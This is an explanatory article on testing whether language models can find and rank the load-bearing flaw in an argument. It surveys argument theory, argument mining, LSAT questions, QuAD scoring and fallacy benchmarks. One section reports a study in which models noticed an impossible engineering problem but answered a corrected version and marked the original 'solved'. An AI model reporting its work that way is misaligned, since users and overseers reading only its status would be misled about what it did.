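# Can language models find the load-bearing flaw in an argument?

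## What makes a flaw load-bearing

A load-bearing flaw is a real fault in an argument that, once admitted, removes most or all of the support for the conclusion. Long arguments tend to contain several faults, but most do little harm, such as a wrong date, a strained comparison, or a sentence that overstates its evidence. Someone deciding whether to believe the argument needs to know which fault, if any, undermines its conclusion, and an unranked list of twelve objections doesn't help much with that. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can find the load-bearing flaw and rank it above the lesser ones. People already use these models to draft calculations and comment on papers, and some AI safety researchers want to use the models' objections to help supervise other AI systems.

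The tests rest on older ideas, some from philosophy and some from US Army planning.

### The parts of an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* divides an argument into premises, a conclusion, and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. In "the weather report indicates heavy rain, so you should take an umbrella", the forecast is the premise, the advice is the conclusion, and "so" marks the inference.

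The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) gives the standard definitions of validity and soundness. An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In most everyday and scientific arguments, the premises make the conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it, so a reader can accept every premise and still doubt the conclusion.

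Much of what an argument depends on is unstated. *Informal Logic* describes a Humane Society coordinator who supported a prison sentence for an organizer of dog fights, arguing that the usual minor penalties were not a sufficient deterrent. This reasoning also depends on the claims that penalties ought to deter and that prison deters better. Someone who thinks the purpose of punishment is restitution can agree that the minor penalties don't deter enough without seeing that as a reason for prison.

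Premises can also be linked or convergent. Linked premises support the conclusion only together. For example, "The murderer was very strong, so George cannot be the murderer" needs the unstated premise that George is not very strong. Convergent premises each supply a separate reason, so the others still support the conclusion if one fails.

### Three ways to attack

An objector can deny a premise, deny the conclusion, or deny that the premises support the conclusion. *Argument* (Prakken, 2018), a survey of formal models of argumentation, calls these undermining, rebutting and undercutting. The survey opens with an economics professor, Peter, who says that reducing taxes increases productivity. We infer that it does, since experts are usually right about their own field. An objector might undermine this argument by showing that Peter never said it, or rebut it with evidence that productivity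 falls when taxes do. Prakken's own counterargument is that Peter has political ambitions, and that people with political ambitions are often unreliable about taxes. This undercuts the argument because it leaves little reason to rely on Peter's testimony, but it doesn't dispute that he is a professor who made the claim, or suggest that tax cuts fail to raise productivity.

The ways to attack an argument depend on the kind of inference it uses. No one can consistently accept the premises of a deductively valid argument and reject its conclusion, so an objector can attack only the premises. Prakken calls a step "defeasible" if it holds only in the absence of good reasons to the contrary. An objector can also attack a defeasible step itself or the claim it leads to. A long argument may contain many such steps before its main conclusion.

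In the formal framework Prakken presents, an undermining or rebutting attack succeeds only if the argument it targets is not stronger than the attacking argument, and a reply that defeats the objection restores the original argument. This is a good account of whether an argument survives, but it doesn't measure how much an objection weakens an argument that does survive. Ranking objections requires such a measure.

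### Load-bearing assumptions

People have called assumptions "load-bearing" since at least Assumption-Based Planning, a method the research institute RAND developed while helping the US Army plan its doctrine up to 30 years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating from current trends, which works poorly when the future is very uncertain. RAND's researchers instead started from a plan's assumptions. In *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) counted an assumption as important "if its negation would lead to significant changes" in an organization's operations or plans.

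James Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, replaced "important" with "load-bearing" and defined load-bearing assumptions as those "upon which the success of the plan most heavily rests". Dewar separately called an assumption vulnerable if future events are likely to overturn it. The book illustrates the difference with a dinner for two. The other person's availability is always load-bearing, since without it there is no dinner. It may be very vulnerable on a first date but is probably solid for a spouse's birthday. Planners should worry most about assumptions with both properties, especially those nobody has written down. For example, a host who assumes that the guest will love the seafood menu may never think to ask about allergies.

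Dewar was writing about plans, and *A taxonomy of assumptions*, the book's second chapter, restricts "assumption" to judgments about the future. The idea therefore needs some adjustment to apply to arguments, where a load-bearing assumption is a flaw only if it is false or the author has given too little reason to believe it.

### Centrality, strength and weight

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) quantified a similar pair of properties in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They collected texts that defend a claim or argument, which they call positions, and objections to those positions. Experts rated each objection from 0 to 1 on several scales.

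An objection's centrality is how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false. An objection has centrality *p* if completely refuting those claims would refute the position by the proportion *p*. Centrality doesn't depend on whether the objection succeeds, so "X is false" and "X may not be true" get the same score because both target X. Some questions on the US law school admission test require a yes-or-no version of this judgment, since test takers must identify which assumption a passage relies on.

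Strength measures how much an objection weakens the claims it attacks. An objection has strength *p* if a reader who had found those claims compelling would lower their belief in them by the proportion *p*. The objector's tone and appeals to authority add nothing to the score. An objection that would fit almost any argument on the subject should usually score low, and "the position does not justify its claims", with no further detail, should generally score zero.

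Multiplying the two gives the objection's weight, which is the share of the position it refutes.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which a position holds that X is true, that Y is true, and that either one is enough to establish Z. X and Y are independent, each is 50% likely, and Z has no other support. Z then fails only if X and Y both fail, which has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so Z is 75% likely. If an attack refutes X, Z depends on Y alone and drops to 50%. Z loses 25 of its 75 percentage points, so the attack on X has a centrality of 1/3.

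The product gives the correct loss in this case. If an objection only halves belief in X, from 50% to 25%, its strength is 0.5, and the probability of Z falls from 75% to 1 − (0.75 × 0.5), or 62.5%. The loss is 12.5 points out of 75, or one sixth, which equals 1/3 × 1/2.

How an argument uses a premise determines how much the conclusion depends on it, from not at all to entirely. The table adds two other argument structures to the example, with numbers chosen for illustration.

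| How the position uses X | Z before the objection | Z after refuting X | Centrality of attacking X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X or Y is enough; each is 50% likely | 75% | 50% | 1/3 |
| Z needs both X and Y; each is 50% likely | 25% | 0% | 1 |
| X or Y is enough; Y is 95% likely and X, a hedge, is 10% likely | 95.5% | 95% | about 0.005 |

In a chain, the conclusion needs every premise, so every premise has centrality 1. Objections then differ only in strength, and the load-bearing flaw is wherever the objector has the best case. A chain of ten well-established premises may have no load-bearing flaw, even though all ten premises are load-bearing. By contrast, the conclusion doesn't depend on a hedge. If the author relies on Y and mentions X as a fallback, an objector can refute X completely without affecting the conclusion.

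Centralities also don't simply add up. In the example with two even alternatives, an objection to X or Y alone has centrality 1/3, but an objection to both has centrality 1, so two objections that each look secondary can be fatal together. Cooper and colleagues deal with this by jointly judging the claims that an objection attacks. That works when one objection makes both points, but a critic who ranks single-issue objections one by one could still miss their combined effect.

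Real arguments rarely come with probabilities, so a rater has to estimate them. The line between centrality and strength is also often unclear. Suppose someone objects that approval voting (in which voters may back as many candidates as they like) fails an extremely important criterion, when in fact it does fail the criterion but the criterion is not important. The objection is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting meets every important criterion, and strong but peripheral if its target is only the claim that approval voting meets this one. Its weight, the product of centrality and strength, is low on both readings, so Cooper and colleagues compare raters and models on weight alone.

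### Trivial truths and central failures

An objection can be entirely correct and still not weaken the argument, so the rubric scores correctness on a separate scale, where a nitpick can get full marks. Suppose someone argues only that the single transferable vote resists tactical voting better than first-past-the-post does. The reply that it is more likely to elect extreme candidates may be true, but it has centrality 0 because the person never claimed that the system was better overall. Irrelevance is harder to spot when an objection targets a claim close to the one being made. For example, an objector might answer the claim that an AI's perfect memory makes it *potentially* dangerous by describing a harmless agent that remembers a great deal. This example refutes only the stronger claim that such memory *necessarily* makes an agent dangerous.

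A central objection can fail just as completely. One position in the dataset tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. Its premises are that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and it concludes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". If that were right, the argument would fail, and all three raters gave the objection a centrality of 1. But the premise only reports what someone believes, which is a factual matter, and the raters put the objection's strength at 0, 0 and 0.1. Another objection is that the "ought" is instead in the second premise, because accepting that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, in the sense the argument needs, means accepting that we ought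 to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. The raters gave this objection 1 for both centrality and strength.

Objectors often have to choose between an objection that is hard to dispute and one that is central to the view, and neither kind automatically ranks first. Cooper and colleagues compare two objections to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for well-being. The objection that utilitarianism breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite is hard to dispute but less central, and it becomes nearly irrelevant if the author has limited the theory to finite cases. The objection that consequences are not all that matters challenges the core of the view, but it will always depend on intuitions that a defender may not share.

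An argument can have a fatal flaw and still have a true conclusion. Even if Peter's political ambitions make the testimony worthless, reducing taxes might still increase productivity. The rubric therefore treats arguments and bare statements differently. An objection of weight 1 to a bare statement takes a believer's confidence from certainty to zero, while an objection of the same weight to an argument cancels only the change in confidence that the argument produced. If an argument raised a reader's confidence in its conclusion from 40% to 80%, a fatal objection would return it to 40%, and lowering it further would take separate evidence against the conclusion.

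### Noticing, weighing and reporting

To identify a load-bearing flaw, a critic has to notice the fault, judge how much depends on it, and say so in the final answer. A model can do some of these without the others, and an experimenter who looks only at the final answer can't tell which step failed.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, distinguished between noticing that a problem is impossible and reporting it. They gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was solvable, and the other differed in a single value or assumption that made the situation physically impossible. The prompts did not warn that a problem might be impossible, and every reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve".

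In one pair of problems, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot hold it down. The other data imply that the left end of the beam lifts by 3.49 mm, but the flawed version includes a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra pointed out the contradiction and returned "cannot solve". Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but set the gauge reading aside, answered the corrected problem and returned "solved". Sonnet 5, also from Anthropic, discussed the reading and treated it as confirmation that the end had stayed down. Haiku 4.5, a weaker Anthropic model, based its answer on the reading.

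Fable 5.1's reply was typical of how recent models failed. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject a flawed problem in 12 of 90 replies. All 12 stated the flaw, but 11 then answered a corrected problem and marked the original as solved. A program that read only the status would not have detected the flaw in any of them. AI raters judged which replies had stated the flaw, but numerical checks on the returned answers separately supported the finding that the models had answered corrected problems.

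It is less clear what these replies reveal about how models weigh flaws. The flaw in each twin was fatal by design, so no model had to choose between a serious fault and a minor one. The models may have detected that the problem was impossible and failed to report it properly. Or they may have treated the bad reading as a slip that any sensible engineer would correct, which would be a reasonable judgment about the flaw's importance. The wording of the options made some difference. When Yang and Wang retested four models with "flawed" in place of "cannot solve" and asked for the defect and a reason, three rejected significantly more of the impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

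### Terms from testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models face the same test. One example is Cooper and colleagues' dataset, which now holds 1,461 objections by Epoch AI's count. Ground truth is the answer the scorer treats as correct. Yang and Wang could calculate theirs by two independent methods and require agreement to one part in a million, but for a philosophical argument the nearest substitute is expert judgment.

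Recall is the share of the real flaws that a model reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real flaws. Yang and Wang's results for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model, show why a test should measure both. The model rejected 10 of the 30 impossible problems, so its recall was one third. It also rejected 14 of the 30 valid ones, so only 10 of its 24 rejections were right, a precision of about 42%. Even those 10 were right by luck, because the only objection in its output each time was that the problem was hard to compute by hand.

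A model judge is a language model that rates objections or answers in place of a person. It can weigh objections as badly as any critic. In one test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a model without special training gave scores of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written objections that an expert had rated at 0.1 or below. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could not fully check unaided. In one such method, debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person decide. Cooper and colleagues see their dataset as a step towards making debate work on questions that have no answer key.

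## Working out what an argument depends on

A critic has to know how an argument fits together before judging how central an objection is. Authors rarely number their premises, so the critic has to recover the structure from ordinary prose. Argument mining automates this work and produces a map of the claims, joined by links marked "support" or "attack".

### From prose to a map

A short argument from the April 2025 US Law School Admission Test (LSAT), published in LSAC's *Disclosure Booklet* (2025), shows the steps. Some scholars hold that the Massachusetts colony was the first government outside China to issue paper currency, in 1690. A researcher replies that they are wrong because in 1685 the government of New France, short of coins, gave playing cards an official value and paid its soldiers in Quebec with them. The soldiers could buy goods with the cards or exchange them for coins.

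The first steps are to split the text into separate claims and label them:

- **Conclusion:** the scholars are wrong.
- **Premise:** in 1685 New France gave playing cards an official value and issued them as pay.
- **Premise:** people could buy goods with the cards and exchange them for coins.
- **Background:** New France was short of coins.

The next step is to link them. The two premises together show that the cards were a currency. The coin shortage explains why the government turned to cards, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. If a historian proved that New France had plenty of coins and issued the cards for some other reason, the researcher would still be right about the scholars.

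The last step is to supply what the author left out. The stated premises show that New France issued a currency in 1685, but not that it was a *paper* currency. The argument depends on the missing premise that the cards were paper, and it would fail if they were wood or ivory.

Missing premises are common. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, reconstructed 2,850 arguments with a system called GAAR. The reconstructions had about eight premises each, and on average 41% of those were unstated.

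Supplying them is also risky, so GAAR checks its output. A language model looks for fallacies and drafts a list of premises, then translates the list into logical formulas. A separate program tests whether the conclusion follows from the formulas and removes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses. The language model translates the remaining formulas back into English. A model judge then decides whether the result is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. If it isn't, the language model drafts again.

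Ryu and colleagues illustrate this with an argument that we should allow abortion because we allow contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. GAAR's first draft added a sweeping premise: if any two practices both prevent this, and we allow one, we should allow the other. The conclusion followed, but the judge rejected the draft because the premise would also cover abstinence, which the author clearly didn't have in mind. The second draft mentioned only contraception and abortion. A critic who saw only the first draft could have refuted a premise the author never relied on and thought that this defeated the argument.

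When an argument isn't deductive, GAAR can make it valid by adding a premise of the form "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". An undercutting objection, which targets the inference, then becomes an attack on the added premise. This is convenient for software, but it doesn't help a critic much. Any argument can have such a premise, and the premise is always essential, so a critic who finds it on the map doesn't learn where this particular argument is weak.

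### How well models recover the structure

*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) gathers 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets, including tasks for each of the steps above. It scores most of them by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. GPT-4.1 did best of the eleven models tested. With a few examples in the prompt, it averaged 0.60 on the sixteen argument-mining tasks.

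Splitting the text was a particular weakness. On one set of web discussions, GPT-4.1 scored only 0.21 without examples or training. The scoring counted a passage as a miss if it began or ended even one word off. The best model that Ajjour and colleagues trained for this task reached only 0.27, so the boundaries may partly reflect the annotators' taste. GPT-4.1 is also well behind current models, so these scores are a poor guide to what is possible now.

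*Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can follow the links between claims once a text has been split into pieces. The researchers took arguments that people had already mapped, including student essays, medical abstracts and political debates. They removed one or two claims from part of a map and asked models to pick the missing piece from five options. The wrong options came from elsewhere in the same text, so they were usually on topic. The resulting Argument Reasoning Tasks dataset has 112,212 questions.

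GPT-4o had an average F1 of 54 out of 100 on chains, in which each claim supports the next. It scored 50 on linked premises, 53 on convergent ones and 27 on cases where one premise supports several conclusions. Guessing would score about 20. Removing two convergent premises at once made the task harder. GPT-4o scored 32 on this version, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 42.

GPT-4o did far better on one source, a set of computer-graphics papers, where it scored 90 on chains. Gemechu and colleagues attribute this to the wrong answer options. The papers contained 324 claims on average, against 5 to 26 in the other sources, so a randomly chosen wrong option was often about a different topic. A model could find the right answer by matching topics, without working out which claims supported which.

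Gemechu and colleagues' conclusion that the models rely on surface patterns and don't understand the structure of arguments goes further than the results allow. The answer key records one set of annotators' choices, and another claim from the same text might support the argument's conclusion about as well. Agreement between the annotators was 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, GPT-4o did no better when it could write the missing claim itself and human experts accepted any answer that fitted. Its F1 on 95 such questions was only about 26, mostly because it copied claims already in the text.

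In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) also had models write their own answers. They took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on ethical theories, then gave models the premises and asked for the conclusion, or the reverse. Twelve models scored between 0.39 and 0.51, and all did better at recovering premises than conclusions.

Much of the shortfall came from how the models laid out their answers. They often listed three to six conclusions when the answer key had one. They also split two-part claims, and the model judge then gave no credit for either half. Telling Claude Opus 4.5 how many premises to list raised its score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. Five newer models reached 0.65 to 0.68 when Kierans and colleagues picked the best format for each one afterwards, which inflates their scores. Using a single improved format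 for all five raised their average from 0.51 to 0.58.

The original prompt asked for every conclusion that the premises supported, so a long list was a reasonable reply. But the prompt doesn't explain all of the difference. A critic isn't told how many premises a real argument has, and picking out the main conclusion from several candidates is part of understanding what the argument depends on. The test may also be too easy. Removing the source passage barely hurt the models' performance and often improved it, probably because they already knew these well-known arguments. It is unclear how they would do on unfamiliar arguments, or how well people would do on the same questions.

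Practice at reconstructing arguments seems to help small models with related tasks. Ryu and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen3 on GAAR's reconstructions and then on each of seven critical-thinking tasks, such as choosing the better of two arguments. Both versions did better on all seven tasks than copies trained on the tasks alone. With the added practice, the smaller version's accuracy rose from 86.5% to 90.8% at choosing an argument's unstated premise and from 74.1% to 79.0% on logic questions from graduate admission exams.

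Most of the second gain came from reading arguments. In a control experiment, the smaller model trained on the same argument texts without the reconstructions and still reached 78.3% on the exam questions. On unstated premises, the texts alone gave 88.3%, so reconstruction accounts for more of the improvement there. Results were mixed for models that could already follow instructions. One improved on five tasks and got worse on two, including legal reasoning, where its score fell from 65.4 to 61.8.

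### Admission-test questions

The LSAT tests some of the same skills with cleaner material. Each logical-reasoning question has a short passage and five answer options. Some questions ask for a necessary assumption, meaning one with a centrality of 1.

In one question from LSAC's booklet, a reporter explains why a film had no free advance screenings. The reporter reasons that interest in the film was already high, so the distributors must have decided not to do anything that could reduce it. This explanation relies on the distributors believing that screenings *might* dampen interest. A test taker can check this by supposing that the distributors saw no such risk, in which case the explanation would fail. A tempting wrong option is that the audiences at the screenings would *probably not enjoy* the film. The explanation can hold even if that claim is false, because distributors who expected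 most people to enjoy the film might still not want to take the chance.

Other questions ask for an assumption that would be enough to prove the conclusion. The test-preparation company 7Sage points out that the argument may not actually make this assumption. In one such question, a manufacturer argues that it can't stay in business unless its biggest competitor does, because the competitor's failure would bankrupt some of the suppliers they share. The conclusion follows if the manufacturer can survive only while its specialized suppliers avoid bankruptcy. But the argument would also work with the weaker assumption that the manufacturer can't survive losing the particular suppliers that would fail. Showing that it could survive without one of its other suppliers would refute the stronger assumption but not the argument.

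The playing-card question has this second form too, but there the right answer, that the cards were paper, is both necessary and sufficient.

Flaw questions ask where an argument is most vulnerable. In one, competitors say that a toy manufacturer should withdraw toys that have allegedly injured children. The manufacturer replies that the allegations are unproved, and that even if they were proved, the competitors would deserve no attention because they haven't withdrawn their own harmful toys. The manufacturer's mistake is to dismiss an argument because the people making it don't follow their own advice. One wrong option says that the manufacturer assumes that whatever is unproved must be false. The manufacturer doesn't assume this, and even considers what would follow if the allegations were proved.

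Leading models now answer almost all of these questions correctly. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) tested eight models on the April 2025 exam, released after their training data ended. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 got all 50 logical-reasoning questions right, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 each missed one. On 633 older questions, the five strongest models scored between 97.8% and 99.1%. These models date from 2025, and their successors have almost no room to improve on questions of this kind.

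Reasoning before answering helped a little. Without it, GPT-5 fell from 99.1% to 95.3% on the older logical-reasoning questions, and Claude Opus 4 fell from 97.9% to 94.0%. Small models did much worse even when they reasoned first. A 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got 54% on the 2025 questions. On the playing-card question, it wrote out reasoning in DeepSeek-R1's style but chose the claim that playing cards weren't available in Massachusetts before 1690, which has nothing to do with whether the Quebec cards were paper.

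High LSAT scores show that models can recognize a necessary assumption or a flaw when it is among the answer choices, but the test doesn't require them to come up with it themselves. The wrong choices tend to describe mistakes the argument doesn't make or claims it doesn't need, so a model seldom has to decide which of two real flaws is worse.

### Turning a map into weights

A map can also produce a number for each claim. One method is Quantitative Argumentation Debate (QuAD) semantics, a set of rules for scoring claims from 0 to 1. Every claim has a starting score, *w*. Its final score depends on the final scores of its attackers (*a*₁, *a*₂ and so on) and its supporters (*s*₁, *s*₂ and so on):

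- With neither attackers nor supporters, the score stays at *w*.
- With attackers only, it is *w* × (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × …
- With supporters only, it is 1 − (1 − *w*) × (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …
- With both, it is the average of the last two results.

The calculation starts with the claims that have no attackers or supporters and works towards the main claim, so it requires a map without loops.

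In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) apply the rules to an online debate about random sobriety tests for drivers. All eight claims start at 0.5. The last column of the table extends their example by showing the result of deleting one claim at a time and recalculating.

| Claim | Role | Final score | Main claim's score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random tests deter drunk driving | Main claim | 0.492 | – |
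| 2. A 1995 review found wide agreement that fear of detection matters | Supports 1 | 0.5 | 0.422 |
| 3. Many countries with random tests have seen no real fall in drunk driving | Attacks 1 | 0.75 | 0.859 |
| 4. A Maryland survey found no deterrent effect | Supports 3 | 0.5 | 0.555 |
| 5. States with checkpoints had 20% fewer alcohol-related crashes | Supports 1 | 0.25 | 0.469 |
| 6. Repeat drunk drivers are unlikely to respond | Attacks 5 | 0.5 | 0.516 |
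| 7. Random tests work better than the alternatives | Supports 1 | 0.25 | 0.469 |
| 8. Police catch most drunk drivers in other ways | Attacks 7 | 0.5 | 0.516 |

Claim 4 raises claim 3 to 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75. Claims 6 and 8 cut claims 5 and 7 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 each. The attack alone would give the main claim 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, and the support alone would give it 1 − (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.859. The average of the two is 0.492.

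Without claim 2, the support side falls to 1 − (0.5 × 0.75 × 0.75) = 0.719 and the average to 0.422. The main claim's score drops by one seventh, three times as much as it does without claim 5. This drop is close to a measure of claim 2's centrality, because deleting the claim has the same effect as refuting it completely. An objection that only halved claim 2's score would lower the main claim's score by one fourteenth, which is again centrality times strength.

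Claim 3 is clearly the most damaging objection in the debate, but the table exaggerates the damage. If someone refuted claim 3 completely but left it on the map with a score of zero, the attack side would give 0.5, and averaging that with 0.859 would give the main claim 0.680. Deleting claim 3 would leave the main claim at 0.859. So even a fully refuted objection lowers the main claim's score if it stays on the map. In 2016 Antonio Rago and colleagues published a variant called DF-QuAD ("discontinuity-free" QuAD) to avoid such jumps.

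QuAD has a more serious problem with load-bearing premises, because it treats every supporter as a separate reason. Suppose a conclusion needs both X and Y, and all three start with a score of 0.5. QuAD gives the conclusion 0.875 with both premises, 0.75 with only one and 0.5 with neither. Losing X removes a third of the support, when it should remove all of it. On such a map, the premise that the playing cards were paper would look like one supporting reason among several. Merging linked premises into a single claim fixes this, but whoever draws the map has to notice that they are linked.

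### Comparing models' rankings with the scores

Sanayei and colleagues used QuAD scores to test whether models can detect the structure of a debate without being given its argument map. They gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, only the claims in their original order and asked for a ranking from strongest to weakest. The claims came from 19 short online debates and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury.

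The rankings matched the scores only loosely. On a scale where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect match, the average for the online debates was 0.11 with a plain prompt and 0.46 with a prompt that included three worked examples with step-by-step reasoning. The same change raised the average for the play from 0.11 to 0.35. Even with the better prompt, the models did worse on the two long acts (0.33 and 0.28) than on the short one (0.43).

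The length, position and order of the claims affected the results, though they shouldn't matter. With the plain prompt, the match for the online debates was 0.42 among the shortest quarter of claims but 0.11 among the second-longest quarter. It also varied with a claim's position in the debate, from 0.31 in the second quarter to −0.04 in the third. Worked examples with reasoning almost eliminated the effect of length and reduced the effect of position. Even with the best prompt, Llama 3 70B's match on the online debates fell from 0.45 to 0.34 when Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the claims without changing any links.

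They also asked the models to write out the links. Prompts that produced more accurate maps also tended to produce better rankings, which suggests that part of the difficulty is recovering the structure. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better.

A model's ranking can differ from QuAD's and still be reasonable. Claims 2, 4, 6 and 8 in the sobriety debate all score 0.5 because nobody replied to them, whether they cite a review of the research or a columnist's complaint. It would be sensible to rank the review higher, but a model that did so would get no credit when graded against QuAD. The scores also measure how well each claim survives the debate, not how much the main claim depends on it. Claims 2 and 8 have the same score, yet deleting claim 2 changes the main claim's score three times as much as deleting claim 8.

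Better starting scores would help, but the weights are sensitive to them. If claim 2 started at 0.9, deleting it would lower the main claim's score by 23%, compared with 14% in the example. If it started at 0.1, deleting it would lower the score by 3%. Sanayei and colleagues suggest that language models could estimate the starting scores, but any errors in the models' judgment would then affect the weights.

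The links need the same scrutiny. Claim 8 counts against random tests because police catch most drunk drivers in other ways. But drivers deterred by the tests are never caught, so that fact is weak evidence about deterrence. Removing this one doubtful link would raise the main claim from 0.492 to 0.516, changing the result of the debate from slightly against random tests to slightly in favor.

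## Producing specific objections instead of generic ones

A map of an argument shows where it could fail, but a critic still has to say what is actually wrong with it. Many objections that sound reasonable would fit almost any argument on the same subject.

*Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025) gives the example of someone who argues that you don't need sunscreen today because Dr. Smith says it isn't necessary in May. Suppose Smith is a dermatologist who was advising office workers in northern Norway, and you are about to spend the day on a beach in Spain. The load-bearing flaw is then that Smith's advice doesn't cover your case. The table shows what four ways of generating objections might produce.

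| Method | Objection to the sunscreen argument | What the method tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Name a fallacy from a list | "This is an appeal to authority." | Whether it is a mistake to rely on this authority |
| Ask the standard questions for this type of argument | "Is Smith an expert in skin care? What were Smith's exact words? Do other experts agree?" | Which question matters most, and what the answers are |
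| Build a counterexample | "Someone with fair skin who spends a May day on a Spanish beach will burn." | Faults in claims that allow exceptions |
| Let a model criticize freely | "The argument gives no evidence, relies on one source and ignores individual differences." | The specific fault, which gets lost among remarks that fit most health advice |

The fallacy label is wrong, because Smith is a real expert. Asking for Smith's exact words would reveal the flaw only if someone looked them up. The counterexample comes closest to stating the flaw, though the critic has to know about the beach.

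### Naming the fallacy

Many fallacies misuse a legitimate pattern of reasoning. Citing a climatologist about the climate is reasonable and citing a talk-show host isn't, but the two arguments have the same form. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) tested whether fallacy detectors can tell such pairs apart.

Existing benchmarks mix fallacious texts with "valid" ones, but they hardly test whether a model can tell a fallacy from a valid argument that uses the same pattern. Two annotators checked 183 valid examples from four benchmarks and found only 3 that correctly used the same pattern as one of the fallacies. A detector could therefore do well by treating every appeal to authority as a mistake.

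Singh and colleagues had a language model write new, valid arguments, each with the same topic and pattern as a fallacious comment. Human annotators checked 72 of them and accepted 67. A small classifier trained on CoCoLoFa, a benchmark of news comments, wrongly flagged 59% of the new arguments as fallacious, compared with 17% of the benchmark's own valid comments.

General-purpose models showed a weaker version of the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 24% of the benchmark's valid comments and 38% of the new arguments, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 flagged 54% and 67%. Qwen3.6-27B flagged about 33% of both. But all three tended to label a valid argument with the fallacy whose pattern it shared. Sonnet 5 applied the original fallacy's name to the new arguments 31 percentage points more often than to valid arguments on the same topics with a different pattern.

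These results come from asking the models to name the type of fallacy, and the prompt made a large difference. When asked only whether the argument was fallacious, both Claude models flagged the new arguments *less* often than the benchmark's valid comments, by 8 points for Sonnet 5 and 33 for Haiku 4.5. It therefore seems better to ask what is wrong with an argument before asking for a label. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, so they might do better if allowed to reason.

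Models also often mislabel fallacies. When Ajjour and colleagues tested older models on identifying fallacies, the models scored between 0.21 and 0.51 on one general collection and between 0.03 and 0.13 on election debates.

Some models give low ratings even to arguments without fallacies. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. People gave the comments without fallacies an average of 3.84, compared with 3.59 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.38 from GPT-5.2 and 2.85 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. A low rating isn't necessarily a mistake, since a comment can be badly argued without containing any of the listed fallacies. But Claude's ratings, though harsher than Gemini's, were less useful for telling the two groups of comments apart. Claude rated the fallacious comments only 0.66 points lower than the others,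 while Gemini rated them 1.24 points lower.

People had a different weakness. They rated fallacious comments 2.40 on average when they knew nothing about the author, but 3.35 when the comments were labeled as human-written. The models' ratings barely changed with the label.

### Asking critical questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued more than sixty common patterns of argument and attached to each a set of "critical questions" that an argument of that type should be able to withstand. Suppose someone argues for a higher minimum wage because it would make the economy fairer. This argument proposes a means to a goal, so the critical questions are whether the goal conflicts with others, whether another policy would achieve it better, and what side effects a higher minimum wage would have.

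These questions direct a critic to assumptions that the author may never have stated, but they take work to apply. In *Critical Questions Generation*, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024) filled in Walton's templates for arguments from political debates. They had to edit 39% of the resulting questions by hand, mostly to fix the grammar. They also dropped nine arguments because neither annotator could see how the text fitted the pattern that earlier researchers had assigned to it.

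Two language models then wrote questions about the same debates. Walton's templates mostly produced questions about how the premises relate to each other, while most of the models' questions were requests for evidence or definitions. This suggests that a model criticizing an argument without templates may produce few undercutting objections, which target the inference. The models also wrote many questions that were irrelevant or didn't challenge anything.

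The 2025 benchmark was larger. It has 220 passages from sources such as election debates, a BBC radio program and online comments about airline rules, with almost 5,000 questions written from Walton's templates or by a model. Journalists and fact-checkers gave each question one of three labels:

- **Useful** (61%): the answer could challenge an argument in the passage.
- **Unhelpful** (23%): the question is valid but unlikely to challenge any of the arguments. For example, the answer may be common sense, or the passage may already give it.
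- **Invalid** (16%): the question can't challenge any of the arguments, because it reasons badly, has nothing to do with the passage, introduces a new concept, would fit any text, or only tests reading comprehension.

Agreement between the annotators was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

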